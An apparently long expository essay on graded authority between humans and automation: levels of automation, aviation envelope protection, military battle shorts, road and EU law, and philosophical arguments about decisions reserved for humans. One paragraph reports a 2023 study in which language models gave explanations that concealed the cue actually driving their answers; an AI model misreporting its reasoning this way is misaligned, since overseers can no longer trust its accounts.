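# Who has the last word, human or machine: graded authority over automated decisions in military and safety-critical systems

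## What it means to have ultimate authority over an automated decision

Ultimate authority over an automated decision is the power to settle that decision when a human and a machine disagree. The question of who should have it arises wherever a machine can sense its surroundings, choose a response and carry it out, which now includes aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and weapons. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have debated this since the 1970s. Armed forces, regulators and lawyers have since joined the debate, but there is still no agreed answer.

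*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) gives a simple case. A man is driving fast on a dark night when his car's computer warns him of an obstacle ahead. He sees nothing, wonders whether it is a false alarm, and does not slow down. A collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact, so the computer must either brake by itself now or miss the chance. Suppose it brakes while the driver, still sure the road is clear, presses the accelerator. The one whose input determines whether the car slows down has ultimate authority over its speed.

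Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, define a machine's autonomy as its ability to act without human input, and its authority as its ability to make control inputs that the human operator cannot override. They observe that both generally rise as a system moves from manual towards automatic control, which is probably why people confuse them, but a machine can have much of one and little of the other. If a car brakes unprompted and the driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, the car has autonomy but the driver has ultimate authority. A truck's speed governor has little autonomy, since it acts only when the driver tries to exceed the limit, but it has authority because the driver cannot override it.

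Ability is distinct from authority and means having the skill, information and time to perceive a situation, choose a fitting action and carry it out. The driver cannot see beyond his headlights. The car's sensor may reach further, or it may be wrong. Ability can change from one minute to the next because of darkness, fatigue or a dirty sensor, but authority changes only if someone has arranged for it to.

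Responsibility is the duty to see that things go well and to answer for it if they do not. A machine's designers, its manufacturer or the organization that operates it answer for the machine. A sensible design rule, though real systems often break it, is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) points out that when an accident leaves an operator almost no time to decide, it may be unwise to blame the operator merely for having held all the authority on paper.

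### The ten levels of automation

The standard scale for describing how much a machine may do without human approval comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale has ten levels, and *自動化レベル* (Inagaki, 2018), a short Japanese introduction to the subject, lists aviation, railways, cars and nuclear plants among the fields that still use it. The table below paraphrases the shorter version that Sheridan published in 1992 and includes one later addition, level 6.5.

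| Level | What the computer does | Whose decision stands if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Human |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Human |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Human |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Human |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | Human |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the human vetoes it in a limited time | Human until the time runs out, then machine |
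| 6.5 | Announces what it is about to do, then does it | Machine |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Machine |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human only on request | Machine |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human only if the computer so decides | Machine |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Machine |

The important step is from level 5 to level 6, which changes what happens when the driver does nothing. At level 5, the car on the dark road would ask for permission to brake and would not brake without it. At level 6, it would brake unless the driver stopped it, so doing nothing would amount to consent. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, therefore holds that the human keeps final authority up to level 5 and loses it from level 6 onwards.

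That may be slightly too strict, because a human who objects during the veto window, the limited time in which they can stop the action, can still overrule the machine. More accurately, level 6 gives ultimate authority to a human who is awake, understands what is about to happen and reacts in time, and otherwise to the machine. The veto's value therefore depends on how long the window is and what the human can learn before it closes.

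From level 7 up, the human learns of the action only afterwards, if at all. The scale doesn't specify whether the human can then undo it, which in some settings matters more than the level. In a university lecture that matches the levels to everyday products, Mutlu puts a phone's autocorrect at level 6 because the user gets a brief chance to reverse the change. But autocorrect changes the word before it offers the reversal, so the user can undo the change but not veto it. That difference is trivial for a misspelled word but critical for a missile launch, because a right to reverse the decision is useless once the missile has hit.

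Inagaki, Itoh and Moray introduced level 6.5 in 1997 for emergencies in which automatic action is indispensable but might startle the people it is meant to protect. Human factors researchers call it an automation surprise when an operator sees the machine do something unexpected and has to work out what it is doing and why. At level 6.5 the human receives an explanation just before the machine acts but cannot stop the action. The machine has exactly as much authority as at level 7, but the explanation might keep the human from fighting the controls.

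It would be a mistake to read the scale as running from safe to dangerous. Inagaki (2017), in *Automated Driving*, works through an automated car that is nearing the limits of what it can handle and has to return control to its driver:

- At level 5 the car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving until it has confirmed that he has done so. If he never responds, it brings itself to a low-risk state, such as a stop.
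- At level 6 it gives him ten seconds to take over or veto the handover. A veto also leads to the low-risk state. If he is asleep and does neither, the car's automation disengages when the ten seconds are up, and nobody is driving.
- At levels 6.5 and 7 the automation disengages at once, with notice just before or just after. If the driver does not react, again nobody is driving.

Inagaki ranks level 5 as the least risky of these designs and level 6 as the next least risky. But level 5 is a weak choice for the obstacle on the dark road, because the car does not brake if the driver does not respond. Whether level 5 is cautious or reckless depends on whether the outcome is safe when the human does not respond.

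Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, also notes that the scale deals mainly with who may make the final decision, and much less with how a human and a computer might work together on a problem. She adds that it was never intended as a rigid design standard, but that it did give engineers a language for discussing the choice. The scale also covers only conflicts in which the machine is about to act. It leaves out those in which the human is about to act and the machine either blocks the action (hard protection) or resists it in a way the human can overcome (soft protection).

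### Four functions, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of a system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a single number for the whole system hides the differences between them.

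TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, shows how this works. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes each of its functions. TCAS acquires information by sending radio interrogations to nearby aircraft and decoding their position and altitude from the replies. It then analyses range, altitude and bearing to determine whether another aircraft is a threat. If so, it selects a climb or a descent, and if the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that the aircraft move apart. TCAS announces the manoeuvre but does not fly it. The pilots do, and they have about five seconds to respond. They may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong.

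TCAS is highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, and is at level 4 for decision and action. The pilots have ultimate authority, which carries a risk. In July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over southern Germany after one crew followed its TCAS instruction to descend and the other also descended, against its TCAS instruction to climb.

Inagaki recounts that a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a similar split for air traffic control. It concluded that information acquisition and analysis could and should be highly automated, and that human controllers should make the decisions, apart from certain decision aids then under development. But a machine that controls the information has some influence over the decision. If an engine catches fire during take-off, for instance, the warning system in some aircraft delays the fire bell until the aircraft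 has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it passes the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. The designers had good reason not to distract the pilots at that moment, but the delay means that the pilots make the final decision using information the machine has partly selected.

Miller (2005) argues in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* that Sheridan's levels describe a relationship of authority but reveal little about which tasks the machine is performing. Miller would also specify how broad the delegated task is and what resources come with it. A human assistant who may commit $5,000 without asking has more independence than one who needs approval for anything over $100, even if both are booking the same trip. A description such as "Level 7" is therefore incomplete without the function, the task and the amount of resources the machine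 may use.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military and legal writing mostly uses three broader categories. A human is *in the loop* if the machine cannot act until the human approves, *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while the human watches and can step in, and *out of the loop* if the human cannot intervene. These correspond closely to three modes in a list that Olson and Wuennenberg take from the aviation researcher Charles Billings: management by consent, management by exception and autonomous operation. On the ten-level scale, a human is in the loop at level 5 or lower, and level 6 is the clearest case of on the loop. Levels 6.5 to 9 are harder to place because their category depends on whether the human can stop an action that has already begun.

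Olson and Wuennenberg suggest that the operator's job may get harder when the machine no longer needs approval to act. An operator who must consent needs enough information and time to judge a proposal, which is already difficult under time pressure. An operator who manages by exception has to notice what the machine is doing, work out why, and intervene in time.

"Out of the loop" causes confusion because human factors researchers also use it for an operator who has lost track of the situation after letting the automation run for long periods. An operator can be on the loop by regulation, with a working override button, and still be out of the loop in this psychological sense.

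### Why a fixed level is not enough

Authority can pass between human and machine during operation. This is called trading of authority, and either party can start it. A pilot starts a trade by switching off the autopilot. The automatic ground-collision system in some combat aircraft can also start one. It first warns the pilot to pull up, does not intervene if the pilot manoeuvres hard enough, and takes control if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki and Sheridan stress that when the machine starts the trade, the human is not in command, at least for a while, because the machine determines both whether and when to intervene.

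A transfer of control can also fail halfway. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally commanded a go-around, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. He then decided to land anyway and pushed the nose down, without following the procedure that would have cancelled the command. The autopilot countered his push as if it were a disturbance, trimming the aircraft to climb, and he pushed harder. The aircraft stalled and crashed. The pilot had the authority to cancel the go-around and knew which mode the autopilot was in, but pushing the nose down did not put his decision into effect.

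A level of automation specifies who does what, but not when that allocation should change. Inagaki argues that designers also have to decide this. No single allocation would suit a whole airline flight. Crews usually steer by hand during take-off, give part of the navigation to the automation in the climb, often hand over all of it in cruise, and may take some back for the landing.

Human authority is harder to exercise when time is short. If an engine fails during the take-off roll, the crew should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise continue. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to brake. A computer that waits for their approval may work well at low speed, with plenty of runway left. Close to V1, waiting in effect commits the aircraft to taking off. The level of automation is the same in both cases, but close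 to V1 the crew have almost no chance to use their authority.

A designer could try to choose a level that works tolerably in all conditions, but designers cannot foresee every event in a system's lifetime. According to Inagaki, this is the most obvious reason for keeping human operators at all. A graded scheme is meant to address this problem with a rule, fixed in advance, that changes who has authority according to the class of situation, such as routine, caution or critical.

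People disagree about whether authority should move in this way. Some hold that a human must always have the last word, however capable the machine and however short the time. Others claim only that certain decisions, above all the decision to kill, must never go to a machine. Still others take the reverse position, that certain decisions should be kept from humans because a human would make them too late or too badly. Supporters of graded schemes let authority depend on how abnormal the situation has become.

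## The case that a human must always have the last word

The claim that a human must always be able to overrule the machine is stated most fully in aviation, where supporters call it human-centred automation. Inagaki traces the usual wording, that the human is "the final authority over the automation", to the researcher David Woods in 1989 and to Charles Billings.

US regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority because that pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. Billings (1991), in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, takes this as an axiom and works out what the pilot needs to meet that responsibility. The pilot must be involved in the operation, which requires a steady flow of information about it. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because it sometimes fails, and can do so only if it normally behaves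 predictably.

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, includes almost the same principles in its *Human Factors Training Manual* and extends them to air traffic controllers. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, likewise insists in *Crew Awareness of Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path Energy* that pilots must be able to override or disengage such systems instantly.

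The principle allows a machine to act first, or to flag a human's action as dangerous, as long as the human can overrule it. ICAO accepts that automation may take command in situations defined in advance, provided that the human can easily countermand it. It also wants automation to monitor the operators and flag actions that could endanger the aircraft, because humans fail unpredictably too.

ICAO also cites a US National Research Council panel that in 1998 favoured a high level of automation for air traffic control decisions involving little uncertainty and risk. Where uncertainty and risk are greater, the panel wanted the machine to do no more than suggest an option, unless the designers could prevent problems such as loss of vigilance and fading skills. On this view, human authority should grow as the situation becomes more abnormal, whereas emergency systems that take control from the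 human reduce it.

### Designers cannot foresee every situation

A machine's response to a situation depends on choices people made beforehand, when they wrote its rules or selected its training data. If they didn't consider the situation, the response may not fit it. Someone then has to notice and have the power to change the response.

Cook, Simpson and colleagues, who work for the maritime arm of the defence company BAE Systems, explain in *Three laws good* why more engineering does not easily close this gap. One of their examples is software that steers a vessel or aircraft with several control surfaces. If every surface works, developers have one configuration to test, but any combination of surfaces can fail. Ten surfaces, each either working or failed, give 1,024 configurations, before considering speed, weather or other faults. Because the amount of testing needed grows exponentially,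 developers tend to prove the software for the intact craft, perhaps with a few single failures, and leave the crew to handle the rest.

Even software with a good record can fail in a situation its designers did not anticipate. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused software that had been written for Ariane 4 and had worked on it. The new rocket flew differently, which produced a number too large for the software to convert, and the rocket was lost.

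Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, found the same pattern in chemical and power plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks they cannot think how to automate, so the operator's job becomes an arbitrary collection of tasks. Bainbridge adds that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Automation therefore shifts some human error to the design stage rather than removing it, and the designers who made the mistakes will not be present to correct them when the plant is running.

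### Humans can adapt to what nobody foresaw

The limits of designers' foresight support human authority only if people cope with the unfamiliar better than machines do. Billings argues that they do, because humans can pick out a signal from noise, reason effectively when they are uncertain, and form abstract concepts. These abilities let them draw analogies when past experience does not cover a new problem.

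His examples include United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City in 1989. The engine in the tail broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without normal flight controls. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. Cook and colleagues add the case of Apollo 13, whose crew used the lunar lander as a lifeboat after an explosion crippled their spacecraft. They doubt that engineers could verify such inventiveness in advance, even if they could build a machine that had it.

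These cases are impressive but selective. Billings himself calls human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents. The crews in both examples also had other people to help them and time to think, about 44 minutes at Sioux City and several days on Apollo 13. Their success is good evidence that skilled people can improvise in minutes or hours, but much weaker evidence about what one person can do in five seconds.

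The comparison also depends on how badly machines cope with novelty. Cummings (2021) argued in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that machine learning has a basic weakness here, because learned vision systems reason only from the bottom up, building a picture from sensory input. Humans also reason from the top down, using expectations to fill in what is missing, so a driver who sees a lane marking half covered by snow can infer where the rest of it runs. Researchers had made one learned vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit by putting four stickers on it.

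Cummings's most telling example is a driverless shuttle that met a lorry reversing slowly towards it. The lorry driver expected it to back up, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, and the two collided. Cummings concluded that machines do well at routine skills such as keeping in lane, but that people have to supply the judgment as uncertainty grows.

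That conclusion was reasonable in 2021 but is too general now. By 2026, learned systems could carry out long chains of reasoning and solve problems that no human had solved, so it is no longer plausible that they lack top-down reasoning as a class. But a particular system can still meet conditions its makers have not prepared it for, and skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee good perception on a dark road.

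In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed and some cars stood blocking the streets. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This is one event, described by the company itself, but the human check was part of the problem. Whether humans handle novel situations better than machines must now be judged for each system, under the time limits it faces.

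### Responsibility without authority

The remaining argument would hold even if machines and humans coped equally well with surprises. ICAO sets it out roughly as follows. Pilots and controllers are responsible for safety, which includes detecting failures in the automation, correcting their effects and keeping the operation safe until the automation works again. Nobody can make automation failure-proof, so if it can block the operators, it can prevent them from doing the work they are accountable for.

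This would be unfair, and ICAO holds that operators should never be liable for failures unless they have full command of the system. It would also be unsafe, in ICAO's view, because worrying about liability makes people perform worse. Operators who do not understand what the machine is doing, or why, may distrust it so much that they stop using it properly.

The argument shows that responsibility and authority belong together, but not that both belong to the operator. A society could instead give the machine the last word and hold its manufacturer responsible for the results. ICAO treats the operator's responsibility as accepted and does not argue against this alternative.

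Cook and colleagues suggest that manufacturers might be reluctant to give up formal human command because of liability. A company that claimed its automation could manage all circumstances might have to prove it, which is close to impossible, and could be liable whenever the automation failed. Leaving a human formally in command is cheaper, so companies have a reason to support human authority on paper whether or not the human can use it.

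### Limits that a crew can push through

Aircraft makers have had to address this debate in their designs. In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers relay the pilot's commands to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, and can keep the aircraft within limits the designers consider safe. Engineers call this envelope protection.

Airbus mostly uses hard protection. In normal operation, an A320's computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing has preferred soft protection. If the pilot of a 777 banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can still bank more steeply by pushing harder.

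Boeing's approach follows from the argument about foresight, because an emergency might call for a manoeuvre that the designers ruled out. Its supporters can point to a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, twice the load the aircraft was designed for, which tore away parts of the tail, but everyone on board survived. Perhaps a gentler recovery would also have worked, but few pilots would want a computer to restrict them to one.

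Airbus can reasonably answer that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely manage, without having to judge where it will stall. Hard protection might also have kept the 747 out of its dive. Accident rates do not settle the dispute, since both makers' airliners are very safe and differ in many other ways. Neither company is entirely consistent. Airbus crews can escape the hard limits by switching off certain computers, if they know which ones and have the time, and Boeing's 737 MAX had software that repeatedly pushed the nose down against its pilots' inputs.

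*Operator or Automation?*, an episode of the safety podcast DisasterCast, discusses whether designers should prevent every state they judge dangerous or let the operator do anything at any time. The question arises for envelope protection, railway signals and the dose limits on hospital infusion pumps. The episode's military example is the battle short, a switch that keeps equipment running when its protective devices would otherwise shut it down. The name comes from the practice of shorting fuses before combat.

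According to *TM 9-6115-730-10*, the operator of a 200-kilowatt US Army generator lifts a cover and turns on the battle short switch to override every protective device except the emergency stop and those for overspeed and short circuits. *TM 9-6115-668-13*, the manual for a smaller generator, lists the risks of using the battle short, including that low oil pressure can destroy the engine and overheating can destroy the windings. *Battle Short Mode of Operation* describes a similar switch that keeps some military computers running when they overheat.

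Crews have used battle shorts on far more dangerous machinery. In May 1981 the British nuclear submarine HMS *Sceptre* collided with a Soviet submarine. The damage would normally have shut down the reactor automatically, but her captain engaged the battle short to keep the vessel under control, according to The National Interest's *40 Years Ago, Two British and Russian Submarines Collided at Sea* (2021).

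With the battle short, a human overrides a protective device because the human has a wider view of what is at stake. This adds a reason for human authority that has little to do with foresight. The device may correctly indicate that an overheating generator is about to fail, but it does not account for the ship or radar that might be lost if the power goes off.

Even so, a battle short doesn't always put a human in charge. *TM 9-6115-669-13&P* covers a generator that powers a radar system. A signal from the system's control station normally turns on the generator's battle short during phases when power must not fail, and the crew is meant to use the switch by hand only for short periods. In that design, one machine overrides another under a rule that people set beforehand.

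### The last word in law

Road law once stated the principle very broadly. Article 13 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". Inagaki (2011) observed in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* that a car which only warns its driver complies easily, because the driver still decides what to do. A car that brakes automatically was harder to reconcile with the text, especially if the driver could not override it.

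Governments have since loosened the rule twice. An amendment in force since 2016 accepts systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they meet international technical regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. A system that meets the regulations therefore need not be one that the driver can override. A further amendment, in force since 2022, lets an automated driving system satisfy the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver, as long as the system complies with the law of the country where it operates. As a result, the treaty no longer requires a human to have the last word in every car.

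Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. For most systems, the article doesn't require a human to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

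The Act as passed applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, and can contest the result. A human can therefore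 have the last word after the automated decision is made, which works for a loan because the bank can reverse its refusal.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could have an employee click "approve" on every score the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The court thus considered what determined the outcome as well as who formally made the decision.

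### Taking over at the worst moment

The same gap between formal and real control exists in cockpits and control rooms. Bainbridge's classic paper on it is as much a problem for supporters of human authority as for those who would automate everything. Operators remain in place because the machine cannot handle abnormal conditions, but while it handles everything else, they lose the skills and knowledge they would need to take over.

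Operators who only monitor an automated process lose manual skill, among other things. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Someone who has only watched for months may have become a beginner again. Yet operators usually take over because something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does. ICAO's *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, a paper that four governments put to the agency's assembly in 2019, raises the same concern about airline pilots, whose manual flying skills may be deteriorating for lack of practice.

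Operators also lose their sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this sense. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act without it. The automation can make this worse by compensating for a fault until it no longer can. This happened on the China Airlines 747, where the autopilot had been correcting for a failed engine and the crew did not notice that it was reaching its limit. The crew of Air France flight 447 also had to take over suddenly in 2009, when their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic.

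Watching more carefully doesn't help much. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Also, if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a human, the operator can't check in real time that each decision is correct, and at best can judge whether the results look acceptable.

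Cook and colleagues use invented figures to show how leaving the hard cases to humans affects a safety record. Suppose automation runs a system in simple conditions 90% of the time, with a failure rate of 1%, and humans take over in difficult conditions the other 10%, with a failure rate of 10%. The simple conditions add 0.9 percentage points to the overall failure rate and the difficult ones add 1. More than half the failures then occur in the 10% of the time when humans are in charge, and investigators may record them as human error, although the humans were given only the hard cases.

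Critics conclude that formal authority is useless without the time and information to exercise it. Inagaki notes that a cockpit warning of high ground comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. The driver on the dark road has far less time and far less training than a pilot. If he has no chance to work out whether to overrule the car, he has the last word only legally.

Supporters of human-centred automation accept most of this criticism but argue that the answer is better design. Besides authority, ICAO requires designers to give operators meaningful tasks throughout the operation and enough information to follow it, without flooding them. When there will be no time to explain a decision, the automation should alert operators beforehand, as TCAS does when it points out nearby traffic before telling pilots to climb or descend. On this view, if an operator cannot use the override, the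 system is badly designed, and removing the override would not fix it.

Bainbridge offers more specific remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic alarms could do the watching that humans do badly. If operators must check the computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that a human can follow, even if this is less efficient. All of this costs money, and she points out that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators also can't reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so operators can practise general strategies for such faults but not the specific response. This limit bears directly on the argument from foresight.

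Bainbridge does not defend human control for the fastest failures. A process that can go wrong within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she advises against building the process.

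## The case that some decisions must never be given to machines

A rule that humans can always overrule the machine still lets the machine decide first. Some writers want a stricter rule under which certain decisions are reserved, meaning that only a human may make them, even if the machine would decide well.

The best-known early case for such a rule is Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. He was alarmed when people confided in it and when some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. According to Just Tech's short account of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, its central distinction is between deciding, a calculation that someone can in principle program, and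 choosing, which takes judgment. Weizenbaum argued that judgment draws on emotion and other things outside mathematics, and that computers lack the compassion and wisdom to choose.

Weizenbaum accepted that computers could rule on court cases or assess psychiatric patients, and that they might sometimes reach correct decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, because he saw the computer as an outsider to human life, much as a person can be an outsider to another culture, and thought its reasons could never fit the situation.

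*Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Thompson, 1985) suggests why the basis of a criminal judge's decision might matter even when the decision is correct. People want a judge to be merciful as well as accurate, and a judge who shares the defendant's humanity and feels responsible for the sentence will decide differently because of it. Professional training doesn't test for this humanity because everyone assumes human candidates have it. A machine would have to demonstrate it, and the only test Thompson would trust is whether the machine could pass as human in everyday life. But human judges can also be tired or prejudiced, so some defendants might reasonably prefer a machine.

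### Competence is a matter of evidence

The most careful early reply to Weizenbaum was *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979). Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, first argued that computers do make decisions. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach and chose a move. It improved its scoring formula by playing many games and eventually beat a human champion.

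Moor argued that calling the users of such a program the real decision-makers confuses the ability to make decisions with the authority to make them. A president gets authority from the voters but still makes the decisions, and people can delegate authority to a computer in the same way.

How well a computer decides is then an empirical question, though logic sets some limits. For example, no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. But humans can't do this either, and would probably be worse at it. In 1979 Moor thought nobody knew whether computers would match people at most intellectual activities, and he criticised both enthusiasts and sceptics for claiming to know.

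There is now good evidence on how well machines perform many activities, including some close to Weizenbaum's own examples. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges, and that AI systems can diagnose patients better than many doctors.

Moor also considered what should count as evidence of competence. Some decisions have clear standards. A horse either wins or loses, so a gambler who regularly picks winners is competent even if he can't explain how. Other decisions have fuzzy standards, because people disagree about which answers are correct. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were right, but people can ask the professor to justify them.

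Moor thought computers could meet this second kind of test too. MYCIN, a 1970s program, used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections, and could show a doctor how it had reached its conclusions. Its record could not be perfectly clear because experts disagree about some treatments, but in an early evaluation experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

Moor answered Weizenbaum that an outsider who lacks information will decide badly, but an informed one may decide very well. For example, a computer never catches a bacterial infection but may still be very good at choosing a treatment for one. Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous, since it could mean the computer's internal workings or the reasons it gives, and he argued that Weizenbaum had not shown that either must be unacceptable. A computer might one day support its rulings with detailed precedents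 and a superb theory of justice. This may never happen, but nobody can rule it out in advance.

I find... 

A human judge who opens a ruling with those words is supposed to give the reasons that actually led to it. MYCIN's explanations met that standard because they came from the same rules as its recommendations. A modern language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Human judges rationalise too, but a good explanation is now weaker evidence of a machine's competence than Moor supposed.

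Moor did not want people to trust computers easily. If a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, the computer may only have listed the employees with the least seniority. He wanted people to ask exactly what the computer is competent to do and how anyone has demonstrated it.

### The one decision Moor would reserve

Even a competent computer might lack the right to decide. Moor considered a rule that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. The rule has some appeal, since people don't want a computer to choose which shoe they put on first. But he thought people's wish to make certain medical decisions should give way if a computer could save many lives by making them.

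He also rejected a rule barring computers from any decision that humans make more competently, because some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it may be worth a loss of quality. He rejected a general human right of override too. He argued that people should look at the consequences in each case and use the computer if it serves their goals better.

Consequences are good or bad only by some standard, so Moor made one exception. He argued that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which take priority. His examples include human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth. We have no higher standard for checking a choice of basic values, and a computer free to make that choice might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of humans. Moor thought this left computers a wide range of decisions, because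 people rarely change their basic values.

The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017, include a similar rule. It says that humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, in pursuit of objectives that humans have chosen (Conn, 2017, *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*).

Moor wanted humans to set the priorities among values. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that computers cannot keep to this limit, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. A program that recommends whom to release on bail, for example, must weigh the harm of jailing someone who would have returned to court against the harm of releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, which requires some ranking of liberty and safety.

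The psychologist Joshua Greene raises a related difficulty in Conn's article. Someone who asks an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee must not murder anyone or spend all the company's money, because the employee already understands these limits. Greene asks how people can delegate anything to a flexible, open-ended machine without delegating everything.

Moor could answer that legislators should decide how much risk to accept for the sake of liberty, and that the program should only apply their decision. This might work for bail, but it gets harder as tasks become more open-ended, because nobody can list every conflict of values beforehand and the machine will have to settle some of them. Moor's limit therefore works better as a duty on people than as a boundary between two types of decision, though reading it this way concedes much of Johnson's objection. People should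 settle the most important conflicts themselves and check how the machine handles the rest.

### Deference and abdication

In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) argues that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether human or computer, but can't reasonably give up what he calls background oversight. They must be prepared to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is still doing what they authorised, and to withdraw its authority if not.

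According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Kuflik distinguishes overriding a computer case by case from overriding it through periodic reviews, and uses the way people deal with doctors as a guide to balancing the two. For instance, a patient under anaesthetic cannot overrule the surgeon but can find another one for the next operation.

Human-centred automation is more demanding than periodic review because it requires that the operator be able to override the machine at any moment. Periodic review could leave the machine with the final say over a single decision, while people keep the power to take that authority away later. Periodic review suits decisions that recur often and whose mistakes people can survive, but it offers little protection when the first mistake could be catastrophic.

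Kuflik also warns that people may rely on computers for so long that they lose touch with the experience the programs were based on. People's own mistakes would then do more damage. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators who lose their skills, but Kuflik's applies to anyone who has to judge whether an automated expert is still any good.

He would keep some tasks, such as choosing a gift for a friend or solving the daily crossword, for humans even if computers did them more reliably, because handing them over defeats their purpose. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, also found that participants valued taking part in some activities for their own sake, apart from considerations such as trust and financial benefit. This is a good reason to keep a decision for oneself, but it justifies forbidding everyone from delegating that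 decision only when one person owes another a human decision, and the most serious example is the decision to kill.

### The decision to kill

People who agree that only humans should decide to kill may still disagree about when a machine is deciding. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) holds that humans must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values, and that machines may only carry these decisions out. A guided torpedo does this, because the crew has already chosen its target.

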